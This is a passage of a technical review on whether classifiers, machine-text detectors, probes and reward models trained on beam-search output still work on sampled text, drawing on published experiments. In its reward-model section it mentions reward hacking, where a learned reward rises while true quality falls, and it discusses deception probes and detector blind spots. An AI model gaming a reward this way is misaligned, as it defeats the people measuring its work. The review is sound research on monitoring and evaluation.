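If no setting is right everywhere, training has to compromise, and the training distribution determines the terms. Suppose the classifier in the example is too small to use two cues and must choose one:

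| Cue | Error on plain | Error on unusual | Error on training set | Error on scored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 8% |

Training selects cue A because it has the lower error on a set that is 95% plain. In use, cue B would make fewer than half as many errors as cue A. Shimodaira's remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that are more common in use than in training, would favour B.

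This problem is most likely for small classifiers, such as a filter that must use little compute because it runs on every reply, or a probe, which takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. A large classifier could learn both cues, but its training might end before the rare texts have had much influence, which would have a similar effect.

### Texts the classifier never saw

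A classifier that can learn the correct rule may still not learn it, because several rules may fit the training data equally well. In the derivation above, θ* has the lowest possible expected loss on beam-search text, but many other parameter settings may have the same loss. More beam-search text would not distinguish θ* from those settings, even if they score sampled text differently.

Suppose beam search returned no insults for any prompt, although 5% of samples are insulting. A classifier that identifies insults perfectly would have zero training error, but so would one that labels everything "not insulting". The second would have a 5% error rate on samples because it would miss every insult. Collecting ten times as many beam-search completions or reweighting them wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers by training error, because none of the completions would be insulting.

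Siry and colleagues split their error bound according to whether the training and scored distributions overlap. Where they do, the error on scored texts is at most the training error, adjusted for how much more common those texts are in use than in training. For scored texts with no counterpart in training, they have to assume that the classifier is always wrong.

That assumption is too pessimistic for most classifiers. A data set with one beam-search reply for each of 10,000 prompts still contains up to 10,000 different replies, and a sampled reply to one prompt may resemble a beam-search reply to another. A classifier that starts from a pretrained language model may also recognise insults that weren't in its labelled data. Similarly, Ben-David and colleagues' distance D becomes large only when plausible classifiers disagree about the unseen texts, so the absence of those texts doesn't matter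 if every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer on them.

### Decoding artefacts as shortcuts

Beam search can also leave artefacts in the training text. If an artefact often accompanies a label, the classifier can lower its training error by detecting it, even if it has learned nothing about the attribute.

Artefacts can be frequent and easy to detect. When Yoshida repeated the exact search on LLaMA-7B with empty replies blocked, 17.2% of the most probable replies were the same fragment of typesetting code, `\end{code}`. Annotators would presumably mark them all as unhelpful. A classifier could learn to recognise this string perfectly and still be unable to tell a helpful paragraph from an unhelpful one.

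A calculation with invented labels shows how a shortcut can pass unnoticed. Suppose that 30% of beam-search replies and 0.4% of sampled ones end in a loop, close to what Holtzman and colleagues found for GPT-2 with beam search and nucleus sampling. Annotators call 90% of looping replies bad, along with 20% of the rest. The classifier learns only that looping replies are bad:

| | Beam-search text | Sampled text |
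|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Share of bad replies caught | 66% | 2% |

The classifier now labels nearly all sampled replies as good, so it no longer works as a filter. Its accuracy barely changes because most sampled replies are good.

The labelling rule can create such a connection too. To train a classifier that would guide beam search, Yoshida and colleagues generated LLaMA-7B completions for 14,000 instructions and graded them with an existing reward model. A completion counted as good only if it wasn't empty and scored above 2.15, and 82.4% failed. Because every empty completion was labelled bad, part of the classifier's accuracy could have come from spotting them. It would be right to reject them, but accuracy gained this way would be a poor measure of how well the classifier grades full replies.

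### A changed rate and a misplaced threshold

A team usually turns a classifier's score into a decision with a threshold, for instance by blocking every reply scoring above 50%. The right threshold depends on how common the attribute is, and beam search can make an attribute look more or less common than it is in sampled text.

Suppose 20% of the training replies are refusals, because stock refusals are often the most probable reply, but only 5% of sampled replies are. By Bayes' rule,

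odds of a refusal = (rate / (1 − rate)) × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more often it appears in refusals than in other replies. Evidence of strength 4 gives odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1 in the training set, and so a score of 50%. Among sampled replies, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.053 × 4 = 0.21, or a probability of 17%. A team that blocks replies at a score of 50% would therefore block some that are refusals only one time in six. To keep the intended meaning, it would have to raise the threshold to 83%.

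A classifier may need a new threshold under covariate shift, even though the correct label for each text stays the same, because it rarely uses everything in a text. It may give the same score to a polite refusal and to a helpful reply that opens with an apology, and the best score for texts it groups together this way depends on the proportion of refusals among them. A classifier that told every such pair apart would not need a new threshold.

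*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) treats a changed label rate, or prior shift, separately from covariate shift, because correcting it means adjusting the classifier's probabilities after training instead of changing how the classifier is trained. The calculation above assumes that refusals look the same in both sets, and that other replies do too. Beam search changes the wording as well as the label rates, so 83% would be only a starting point.

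### When the mismatch does little harm

The shift does little damage if the classifier can represent the correct rule, the training data are varied enough to single it out, and the correct label for a text doesn't depend on how the text was decoded. With the Amazon reviews, a linear classifier could represent the rule, but the training data didn't determine it. Ben-David and colleagues expected a single good rule to exist for all products, with positive weights for positive words and negative weights for negative words. But a classifier trained on book reviews doesn't learn that "defective" is a bad sign in a review of a deep fryer.

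For an attribute with a simple, stable sign, such as whether a reply contains a telephone number, a few thousand beam-search completions may be enough to train a classifier, as long as some of them contain one. Subtler attributes, such as sarcasm or factual error, can take forms that beam search seldom produces. The choice of decoding method may also shift human labels a little, because an annotator who has just read fifty bland replies may call a mildly rude one offensive.

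For a classifier that scores unfinished text, the correct scores depend directly on the decoding method. Yoshida defines the target of such a classifier as the probability that the finished output will have the attribute, given its beginning. A beginning that leads to an insult 10% of the time under sampling may never lead to one under beam search. A classifier trained on beam-search completions is therefore wrong about sampled text even if it has learned its data perfectly.

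Discriminators have the same difficulty with complete texts. Suppose, in the two-token example, that people write each text as often as the model samples it, and that half of all texts come from people. If the machine texts are samples, every text has a 50% chance of being machine-made. If they come from beam search, which always returns the B text, that text has a 74% chance of being machine-made (1 / 1.36), and every other text is certainly human. A perfect discriminator for beam-search text would therefore attribute 64% of the sampled machine texts to people.

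## How well do detectors of machine text transfer between decoding methods?

Most direct tests of changing the decoding method between training and use have been done on discriminators. Trained discriminators have made the same kind of mistake as the perfect discriminator in the two-token example, and some have rated machine text from an unfamiliar decoding method as more human than text people wrote.

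### Greedy and sampled summaries

The experiment closest to training on beam search and scoring samples appears in *ColdGANs* (2020), by Scialom, Dray and colleagues. They wanted to use a discriminator's score as the reward for training a text generator, so they needed to know whether it could be trusted on the texts the generator would sample. They took one summarisation model and generated summaries at three temperatures: T = 0, T = 1 and T = ∞, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely and the output is gibberish. They trained a discriminator on each kind of summary, along with human-written ones, and a fourth on all three kinds together. Each discriminator then scored every kind of text. These are the average probabilities that it gave to a text being human:

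| Discriminator trained on | Human text | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| T = 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| T = ∞ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The discriminator trained at T = 0 works well on T = 0 summaries, giving them an average 0.17 probability of being human. But it gives T = 1 summaries 0.84, which is higher than the 0.79 it gives human summaries. The discriminator trained at T = 1 gives T = 1 summaries 0.23 but T = 0 summaries 0.76, almost the same as it gives human ones. These averages are not error rates, but each discriminator scores human summaries and those from the other temperature so similarly that moving the threshold is unlikely to fix the problem.

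Training the discriminator on all three temperatures removes the blind spots but narrows the gap between the scores for human and machine text. T = 0 and T = 1 summaries both score 0.24, but the score for human text falls from 0.79 to 0.69. The gap is therefore 0.45 for both kinds of summary, compared with 0.62 for the T = 0 discriminator on T = 0 summaries and 0.56 for the T = 1 discriminator on T = 1 summaries.

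Scialom and colleagues also tested the discriminators on summaries from a version of the generator saved one epoch before the final one. With the temperature unchanged, the average score rose only from 0.17 to 0.26 for the T = 0 discriminator and from 0.23 to 0.31 for the T = 1 discriminator. Changing the temperature raised the scores by 0.67 and 0.53. A team that updates its discriminator to match the latest model could still get poor results if it overlooks the decoding settings.

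A likely explanation is that human text is less predictable than greedy text but more predictable than plain samples, as Holtzman and colleagues' perplexity measurements for GPT-2 showed. A discriminator trained on greedy text can learn to treat predictable text as machine-made, and it would then mistake samples for human text. One trained on samples can learn to treat odd word choices as machine-made, and it would then miss greedy text, which has few of them. Consistent with this, the discriminator trained on greedy text (T = 0) gives random tokens a 0.92 probability of being human, while the one trained on samples (T = 1) gives them 0.09.

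Scialom and colleagues concluded that they could not train the discriminator on text near the generator's mode and then use it to reward ordinary samples. They drew both the discriminator's machine-written training texts and the samples it scored from the same sampler, which favored high-probability text more than ordinary sampling does, and used importance weights to correct the generator's training.

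### Is greedy decoding a fair stand-in for beam search?

Decoding at T = 0 is beam search with a width of 1, so this experiment is close to training a classifier on beam-search completions. Wider beams can return different texts, as they did in the two-token example, and the question is whether a discriminator would classify them differently.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, give some reason to think that the completions would look much the same. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and had them write 256-token continuations with several decoding methods. They measured the text with a diversity score, which is low when a passage repeats itself, and self-BLEU, which measures the similarity between passages.

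| Source of text | Diversity, GPT-2 | Diversity, SmolLM2 | Self-BLEU, GPT-2 | Self-BLEU, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.0 | 7.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 16.8 | 6.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Plain sampling | 94.9 | 90.8 | 24.1 | 37.7 |
| Human writers | 88.8 | 88.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

Greedy and beam-search text are far more like each other than like samples. Human text falls between beam search and sampling on both measures, as it did for perplexity. A discriminator trained on beam-search text could therefore plausibly learn to treat repetition as a sign of machine text and classify sampled text as human, just as the T = 0 discriminator did. Drayson and colleagues did not test this, however. Summaries are also shorter than these passages and more constrained by their source, so repetition may be a weaker clue in them.

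### Transfer among sampling methods

A larger experiment shows that discriminators can fail even when every decoding method involves sampling. For *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 Large with top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) and plain sampling. They paired the text from each method with the same human-written web excerpts. After they removed short texts, each training set had about 210,000 machine excerpts and 201,000 human ones, and each test set had about 4,000 of each.

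They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classification, on each set. With excerpts of 192 tokens, the discriminators had these accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Plain samples | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mix of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

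Random guessing would score about 50%. The discriminator trained on top-k text is the most accurate on its own kind of text and the least accurate on plain samples. The one trained on plain samples does nearly as badly on top-k text. The nucleus-trained discriminator scores between 78% and 81% on every test set, perhaps because sampling with p = 0.96 cuts off only a little of the tail, so the text falls between the other two kinds. The discriminator trained on a mixture avoids the worst failures, but it is 7 to 10 points less accurate on nucleus and plain samples than discriminators trained on those methods alone.

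Chance variation in training can't explain gaps this large. When Ippolito and colleagues trained five discriminators on mixed data, the standard deviation of their accuracy was about 1 point or less on each test set.

Top-k text is easy to recognise because the method never produces unlikely words. With k = 40 and no prompt, a text can begin with only 40 different tokens, and a discriminator given only the first two tokens was about 90% accurate. When each machine text began with a token taken from human text, accuracy on two tokens fell to about 65%. Much of what the discriminator had learned was a side effect of k = 40 that a different decoding method would not reproduce.

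### Which mistakes the discriminators make

An accuracy of 43.8% could come from missing machine text, labeling human text as machine-generated, or both. Ippolito and colleagues' calibration figures help distinguish these errors. Each figure is a discriminator's predicted probability of "machine-generated", averaged over a test set. Because about half of the texts are machine-generated, the average should be near 50%. The top-k discriminator averages 60.9% on its own test set but only 14.5% on the plain-sample one. The plain-sample discriminator averages 38.3% on its own test set and 7.3% on the top-k one. The nucleus discriminator stays between 48.9% and 51.7% on all three.

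Combining these averages with the accuracies gives a rough estimate of how often each discriminator flags each kind of text as machine-made. Let m be the share of machine texts that it flags and h the share of human texts. With equal numbers of both,

average flagged = (m + h) / 2

accuracy = (m + 1 − h) / 2

so m = average + accuracy − 0.5, and h = average − accuracy + 0.5. This treats the average probability as the share of texts flagged, which is reasonable if most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

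| Trained on | Human text flagged | Top-k text flagged | Nucleus text flagged | Plain samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 21% | about 100% | 35% | 8% |
| Nucleus | 20% | 78% | 83% | 77% |
| Plain samples | 7–10% | 5% | 36% | 70% |

Each of a discriminator's three test sets gives a separate estimate of its figure for human text. The three estimates agree to within half a point for the first two discriminators and within three points for the last, which suggests that the approximation is sound.

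The discriminator trained on top-k text flags 8% of plain samples and 21% of human excerpts, so it too labels plain samples as human more often than it does actual human writing. Lowering its threshold would catch more of the samples but also flag more human text. The discriminator trained on plain samples does better on nucleus text, flagging 36% of it and under 10% of human text, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

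Ippolito and colleagues expected the abnormalities of top-k text to appear with any method that overproduces likely words. Beam search overproduces them much more than top-k sampling with k = 40, so detectors trained on beam-search text might transfer to plain samples at least as poorly as detectors trained on top-k text. Their experiment can't confirm this because it did not include beam-search text.

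### A newer model and 37 decoding settings

Results from GPT-2 might not hold for newer models. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, repeated the exercise with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They took 2,000 human texts from several domains and generated a counterpart to each with 37 decoding settings, using half of the texts for training and half for testing. Their discriminators were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Here are some of the average accuracies by group of settings:

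| Trained on | T = 0.5 to 0.9 | T = 1 | T = 1.1 to 1.3 | Nucleus, p = 0.3 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 to 0.9 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 94% |
| T = 1 | 88% | 96% | 99% | 87% |
| T = 1.1 to 1.3 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 52% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.3 to 0.95 | 93% | 77% | 61% | 93% |
| Mixture of all 37 settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 96% |

A discriminator trained on low-temperature samples scores 79% on samples drawn at T = 1, 17 points below one trained at T = 1. The reverse mismatch lowers the score by only 7 points. A team that trained at T = 1 and scored more predictable text would have done better here than one that did the opposite.

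Both losses are smaller than those in the summarisation experiment, where the mismatch removed nearly all of the separation in both directions. One reason may be that the settings were less extreme, since the lowest temperature was 0.5 and the cold group also included T = 0.9, which produces text fairly close to plain samples. Text length may also have helped, because the texts ran to as many as 512 tokens and Ippolito and colleagues found that longer excerpts are easier to classify. The study included no greedy or beam-search text, so its 79% is probably optimistic for a discriminator trained on beam search.

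Training on a mixture of decoding methods worked better than it had for GPT-2, with at least 95% accuracy on every setting. However, the discriminator's average accuracy fell to 72% when Dubois and colleagues kept the same machine texts in the test data but replaced the human news articles with news from another source. The mixture had made the discriminator robust to changes in decoding method, but not to unfamiliar human writing.

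### Detectors with a fixed rule

Some detectors, such as Binoculars, don't learn from labelled examples. Binoculars uses two related language models and compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model. It classifies the text as machine-made if the first value is low relative to the second. A discriminator trained on greedy text might learn a similar rule, so testing Binoculars on other text can show how such a rule behaves there.

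Dubois and colleagues measured performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Chance is 0.5. Binoculars scored 0.993 at T = 0.5 and 0.945 at T = 0.9. At T = 1.1 it scored 0.020, which means it ranked the two kinds of text in the wrong order 98% of the time. Differences in perplexity explain the reversal. Human text had a perplexity of 14.3, compared with 11.1 for samples at T = 0.9, 38.1 at T = 1 and 612 at T = 1.1. Llama's plain samples, at T = 1, were therefore less predictable than human text, as GPT-2's had been.

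Tests over a narrow range of settings can miss this reversal. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which introduced another detector based on predictability, reports average AUROCs of 0.998 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, 0.992 for top-k with k = 40, and 0.9995 for T = 0.8. All three settings make text more predictable than plain sampling. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, which used a different generator and different texts, the same detector scored 0.942 at T = 0.7, 0.873 at T = 0.9 and 0.369 at T = 1.1.

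### A cross-check with existing detectors

*RAID* (2024), by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, is a benchmark of more than six million texts generated by 11 language models in eight domains. It includes both greedy decoding and plain sampling. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors without retraining them, setting each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human texts. The detectors caught substantially more greedy text than sampled text, and this held across detector types, domains and language models.

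Greedy text was easy to detect in RAID, but several of the detectors tested are designed to flag predictable text, and one of the trained detectors was trained on greedy, top-k and plain-sampled text from GPT-2. RAID therefore doesn't show that a discriminator trained only on samples would detect greedy text easily, so it doesn't conflict with the summarisation experiment, in which such a discriminator missed greedy text.

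Changing the language model can reduce detection as much as changing the decoding method. In the benchmark, the same GPT-2 detector identified 99.6% of GPT-2's news articles but only 41.5% of GPT-4's.

### Why other classifiers may transfer better

Discriminators are unusually sensitive to the decoding method because they are trained to predict where a text came from, and decoding leaves traces that are real evidence of the source. If all the machine text in the training data comes from top-k sampling, a discriminator can correctly learn that a text with no rare words is probably machine-made. That rule becomes wrong when the decoding method changes.

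A toxicity classifier's labels don't depend on decoding, so the same traces are at most a shortcut for it. The words that make a reply insulting may be much the same in beam-search and sampled text. A classifier that has learned those words should lose less accuracy than the discriminators above, if its training data contained enough insults. The 43.8% accuracy on GPT-2 samples and the reversed scores for summaries therefore probably overstate how badly classifiers for other attributes will transfer.

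These detection results are not a worst case, however. In all of the trained-discriminator experiments that varied only decoding, the human texts came from the same source in training and testing, so only the machine text changed distribution. When a toxicity classifier or reward model moves from beam-search text to samples, every text it scores comes from the new distribution, including both good and bad replies.

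## Do reward models and behaviour classifiers suffer from the same mismatch?

Reward models and behaviour classifiers probably suffer from the same mismatch, but less severely than discriminators. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a toxicity classifier or reward model was trained on ordinary beam-search completions and tested on samples. The closest is a toxicity experiment that used an unusual kind of beam search. The rest of the evidence comes from classifiers that scored text from an unfamiliar language model or on unfamiliar prompts. It shows how sensitive such classifiers are to changes in their input, but it doesn't isolate the effect of decoding.

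### Toxicity classifiers trained on beam-search text

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write the 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups in *ToxiGen*. Each prompt listed several example statements, either all toxic or all benign, and GPT-3 added another like them. Top-k sampling produced about 260,000 of the statements. The other 14,174 came from ALICE, a beam search of width 10 that ranked partial texts by GPT-3's probability and a toxicity classifier's score, weighted equally.

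The team then fine-tuned two existing toxicity classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on equal numbers of statements from the two methods, and on both sets combined. The table gives AUROCs for ranking toxic statements above benign ones:

| Classifier | Fine-tuned on | Tested on beam-search text | Tested on top-k samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | Nothing further | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| HateBERT | Beam-search text | 1.00 | 0.80 |
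| HateBERT | Top-k samples | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| HateBERT | Both | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa | Nothing further | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | Beam-search text | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa | Top-k samples | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa | Both | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Training on beam-search text instead of samples at least doubled both classifiers' errors in ranking pairs of one toxic and one benign sample. HateBERT put 20% of these pairs in the wrong order after training on beam-search text, compared with 5% after training on samples. For RoBERTa the figures were 23% and 11%. Both classifiers still did better on samples than they had before the extra training, whereas Ippolito and colleagues' discriminators could fall below chance. Training on both kinds of text removed nearly all of the added errors.

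ALICE differs from ordinary beam search, so these losses could be larger or smaller than ordinary beam search would cause. To produce hard examples, ALICE favoured continuations that the steering classifier scored as benign when the prompt was toxic, and continuations it scored as toxic when the prompt was benign. In the resulting text, a high toxicity score from that classifier could be a sign of a benign label. The steering classifier was a version of HateBERT, and HateBERT's initial AUROC of 0.44 on this text, worse than chance, fits that explanation. Fine-tuning may have taught HateBERT to reverse some of its earlier judgements, which would hurt it on ordinary samples, where those judgements were mostly right. Plain beam search wouldn't cause this problem. RoBERTa wasn't used for steering, so its smaller loss of 0.12 is probably the better guide to the effect of plain beam search.

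On the other hand, ALICE was partly a sampling method, so ordinary beam search could differ from sampling by more than ALICE did. GPT-3's interface exposed only the 100 likeliest tokens at each step, and ALICE drew from the permitted ones with top-k sampling. Statements were also limited to 30 tokens, which left little room for the text to repeat itself. ALICE's text was still much more predictable than the top-k text, with an average perplexity under GPT-2 of 23.5 compared with 105.3, after the team dropped statements with a perplexity above 500.

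The training labels were also noisy, because a statement counted as toxic whenever its prompt was toxic. Annotators read 8,960 of the statements. Of those from toxic prompts, they judged only 67% of the ALICE statements and 58% of the top-k statements to be toxic. An AUROC of 1.00 after training on such noisy labels suggests that the beam-search test set was small or unusually easy.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested the classifiers on three collections of human-written text. With training sets of equal size, the choice between beam-search and top-k text changed AUROC by 0.03 or less in five of six comparisons, and by 0.05 in the sixth. Neither kind of training text was clearly better for classifying human-written text.

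### Probes

A probe's input is a language model's activations, which depend only on the tokens in the text, so a given reply produces the same activations whether the model wrote it by beam search or by sampling. Changing the decoding method changes only which texts the probe has to score. Changing the language model is more disruptive in principle, because the probe may have to use one model's activations on text that another model wrote.

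Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested that larger change in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had language models write long, detailed answers to factual questions, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained probes to flag the unsupported ones. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability for each token. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B.

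Probes trained on one model also worked on text from others, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the same model. The training labels were imperfect (a human annotator agreed with 84% of the 50 checked), but the loss from changing models is clearly small. This is encouraging for training on beam-search text, because two models can differ in vocabulary, style and knowledge as well as in the texts they tend to produce. It isn't proof, because the answers from different models may have resembled one another more than a beam-search answer resembles a sampled one.

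Length mattered more. Probes trained on long answers transferred well to short trivia answers, but probes trained only on short answers did not perform as well on long ones. Beam search without a length adjustment tends to return short text, so a probe trained on its output could have the same problem with long sampled replies. Matching the lengths of the training text and the scored text might then help, even if the decoding methods still differed.

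A label for a hallucinated date carries over between models because the date is wrong whichever model wrote it. A deception label is harder to carry over because it depends on whether the model had the correct answer and gave another. The same false sentence could be deceptive from one model and a mistake from another, so a label for one model's text might not apply to the other's. Changing only the decoding method doesn't change the model or the information it has. Results from deception probes that use text from other models could therefore overstate the harm from beam-search training data.

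### Why reward models are different from discriminators

Most reward models learn from pairs of replies in which people, or another model, have marked one as better. The usual formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Only the difference between the two replies' rewards matters, so whatever the reward model adds for a feature they share cancels out. Suppose every training pair consists of two beam-search replies, and none contains unusual phrasing. Training then gives no information about how much to reward unusual phrasing. If the model happens to add one point for it, the error does no harm on beam-search text. But if two sampled replies are equally good and only one has unusual phrasing, the model would assign a 73% probability to people preferring that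 one.

Unlike a discriminator, a reward model trained on pairs from one decoding method isn't trained to treat that method's characteristics as evidence, so it could score unfamiliar text too high or too low. But if the data set pairs beam-search replies with sampled ones, and annotators usually choose the beam-search reply, the reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding text simply for being predictable.

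### Reward models and unfamiliar sources

*RewardBench 2* is a test in which a reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models and compared their scores on this test with how well they worked in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, each reward model chose among 16 replies that the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT had generated. Reinforcement learning started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The results below are for reward models trained with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. Ranges cover repeated runs.

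| Reward model built on | Preference data | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at choosing among Tulu's samples but the worst for training Tulu. Training with two of them barely raised the score from its starting value of 54.1. The two base models are closely related, as both derive from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so even a small mismatch seems to matter in reinforcement learning.

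Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models off-policy because of the model they were built on, whereas the term usually means that the training data didn't come from the model being scored. The reward models in the first two rows of the table were trained on the same preference data, so a difference in training text can't explain the gap between them. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of beam-search training data, but they do show that a reward model can rank a model's ordinary samples well and still be a poor reward for training that model.

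The Skywork row is more relevant because the training text did change there. The Tulu preference data includes replies from the Tulu model whose samples the reward models had to rank. A reward model trained only on Skywork data scored higher on *RewardBench 2* than those trained only on Tulu data, but it did about four points worse in best-of-16 and one or two points worse in reinforcement learning. This would be expected if training on a model's own replies helps a reward model score them. However, the two data sets also differ in prompts and size (270,000 pairs from Tulu and 80,000 from Skywork), and Malik and colleagues attribute the loss in reinforcement learning to the prompts. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data did no harm, so a team with some beam-search pairs need not assume it must discard them.

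Reward models can also come to favour text from a particular source. On 977 prompts answered by eight language models, reward models tended to rank the replies of their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. Training on Tulu preference data strengthened the preference for Tulu's replies, which suggests that a reward model can learn to favour the style of its training text as well as learning the standards used to judge it.

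*RewardBench 2* draws its replies from many models, so a high score there doesn't establish accuracy on any one model's replies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured accuracy separately on off-policy data from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of replies, and on-policy data sampled from the model about to be trained. Reward models that did well on the off-policy data but badly on the on-policy data were poor guides for training. They also tended to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

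That experiment changed the source model, and possibly the prompts, but did not compare decoding methods. It still suggests that a test on beam-search pairs is inadequate for a reward model that will score samples. Even accuracy on samples doesn't guarantee good training. A perfectly accurate reward model that gave all the replies very similar scores led to slower improvement than less accurate ones that spread their scores out.

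The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers further work on replies whose style differs from the reward model's training data. In one experiment, accuracy was 72.3% when both prompts and replies were familiar, and it was highly sensitive to a change in the replies. Another experiment tested implicit reward models, which are language models trained directly on preferences, with their own probabilities used as the reward. Their accuracy fell by up to 7% on a different model's replies, while reward models trained in the ordinary way lost less. A loss of that size would matter for best-of-n, but it is far smaller than the collapse of the discriminators.

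### Process reward models across generators

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so there are more points at which its input may be unfamiliar. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these models on solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions were sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at T = 0.7, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. The process reward models had been trained on solutions from other generators, including versions of Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

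Some reward models transferred poorly. Those trained on Mistral or DeepSeek solutions often helped little when their scores guided a search, and with Llama's solutions the result could be worse than taking the most common answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the change of generator. That can't be the whole explanation, because reward models from the Skywork and Qwen teams improved Llama's results a good deal, although their training solutions hadn't come from Llama-3.1 either. The successful reward models were built on Qwen's mathematics models, which may have mattered more than the source of the solutions.

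Two process reward models from the RLHFlow project allow a cleaner comparison because both were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained on Mistral's solutions, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on DeepSeek's, which averaged 333. In a case study, the model trained on the shorter solutions gave high scores to short, wrong responses, while the one trained on the longer solutions led to correct responses that used more tokens. The case study is only an illustration, and the two sets of solutions differed in more than length. But beam search could plausibly cause a similar problem. If beam-search solutions were systematically shorter than samples, a reward model trained on them could undervalue the longer working that a sampled solution needs.

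### Translation metrics applied to samples

Translation offers a large natural experiment, because beam search is the usual decoding method and learned metrics were probably trained mostly on its output. COMET is the best-known example. It encodes the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation as vectors, and a small network predicts the rating a human would give. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* explains that the ratings come from past WMT shared tasks, a series of translation competitions. Some raters scored each translation on a continuous scale, while others marked its individual errors.

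People now use such metrics to choose translations as well as to grade them. *COMET-poly* (2025), for instance, trained new versions on WMT data up to 2024 and recommends one for picking the best translation from a pool of candidates. If the pool consists of samples, it may contain mistakes that the raters seldom had to judge. Suppose COMET greatly overrates translations with a certain kind of mistake, and one sample in a hundred has it. A pool of 100 independent samples then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such translation.

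*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared candidate pools from beam search, nucleus sampling and plain sampling for English–German translation. One method ranked candidates with COMET-QE, a version of the COMET metric that needs no reference translation. With beam-search or nucleus candidates, the rankers matched or beat the baseline on BLEU and beat it by a wide margin on COMET. Nucleus sampling seemed slightly better than beam search on COMET, and the researchers used it for their large model in later experiments. But with larger translation models, scores on word-matching metrics got worse as the pool grew.

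COMET remains usable on sampled candidates, but we can't tell from these scores how accurate it is on them. The ranker is closely related to COMET, so the translations it chooses score high on COMET partly because of how they were chosen. The fall in word-matching scores could mean that the ranker chose good translations with unusual wording, which BLEU undervalues, or that it chose translations with mistakes that COMET misses.

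*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used this kind of selection to look for a metric's faults. Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores each candidate against the other candidates, as if they were reference translations, and returns the one with the highest average score. With COMET as the scorer, a mistake that the metric tends to miss is more likely to end up in the chosen translation, where it is easier to find. This can reveal particular blind spots, but it doesn't measure how much they result from using ratings of beam-search text.

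To measure that, researchers would need to have bilingual readers rate beam-search and sampled translations of the same sentences, then compare how well COMET agrees with the readers on each set. They would also have to make sure the pairs of translations being compared are equally hard to rank in both sets. Sampled translations vary more in quality, and a good translation is easier to rank above a terrible one than above another good one. Otherwise, COMET could agree with readers more often on samples even if it were worse at judging any given difference in quality.

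## What happens when the classifier steers the search?

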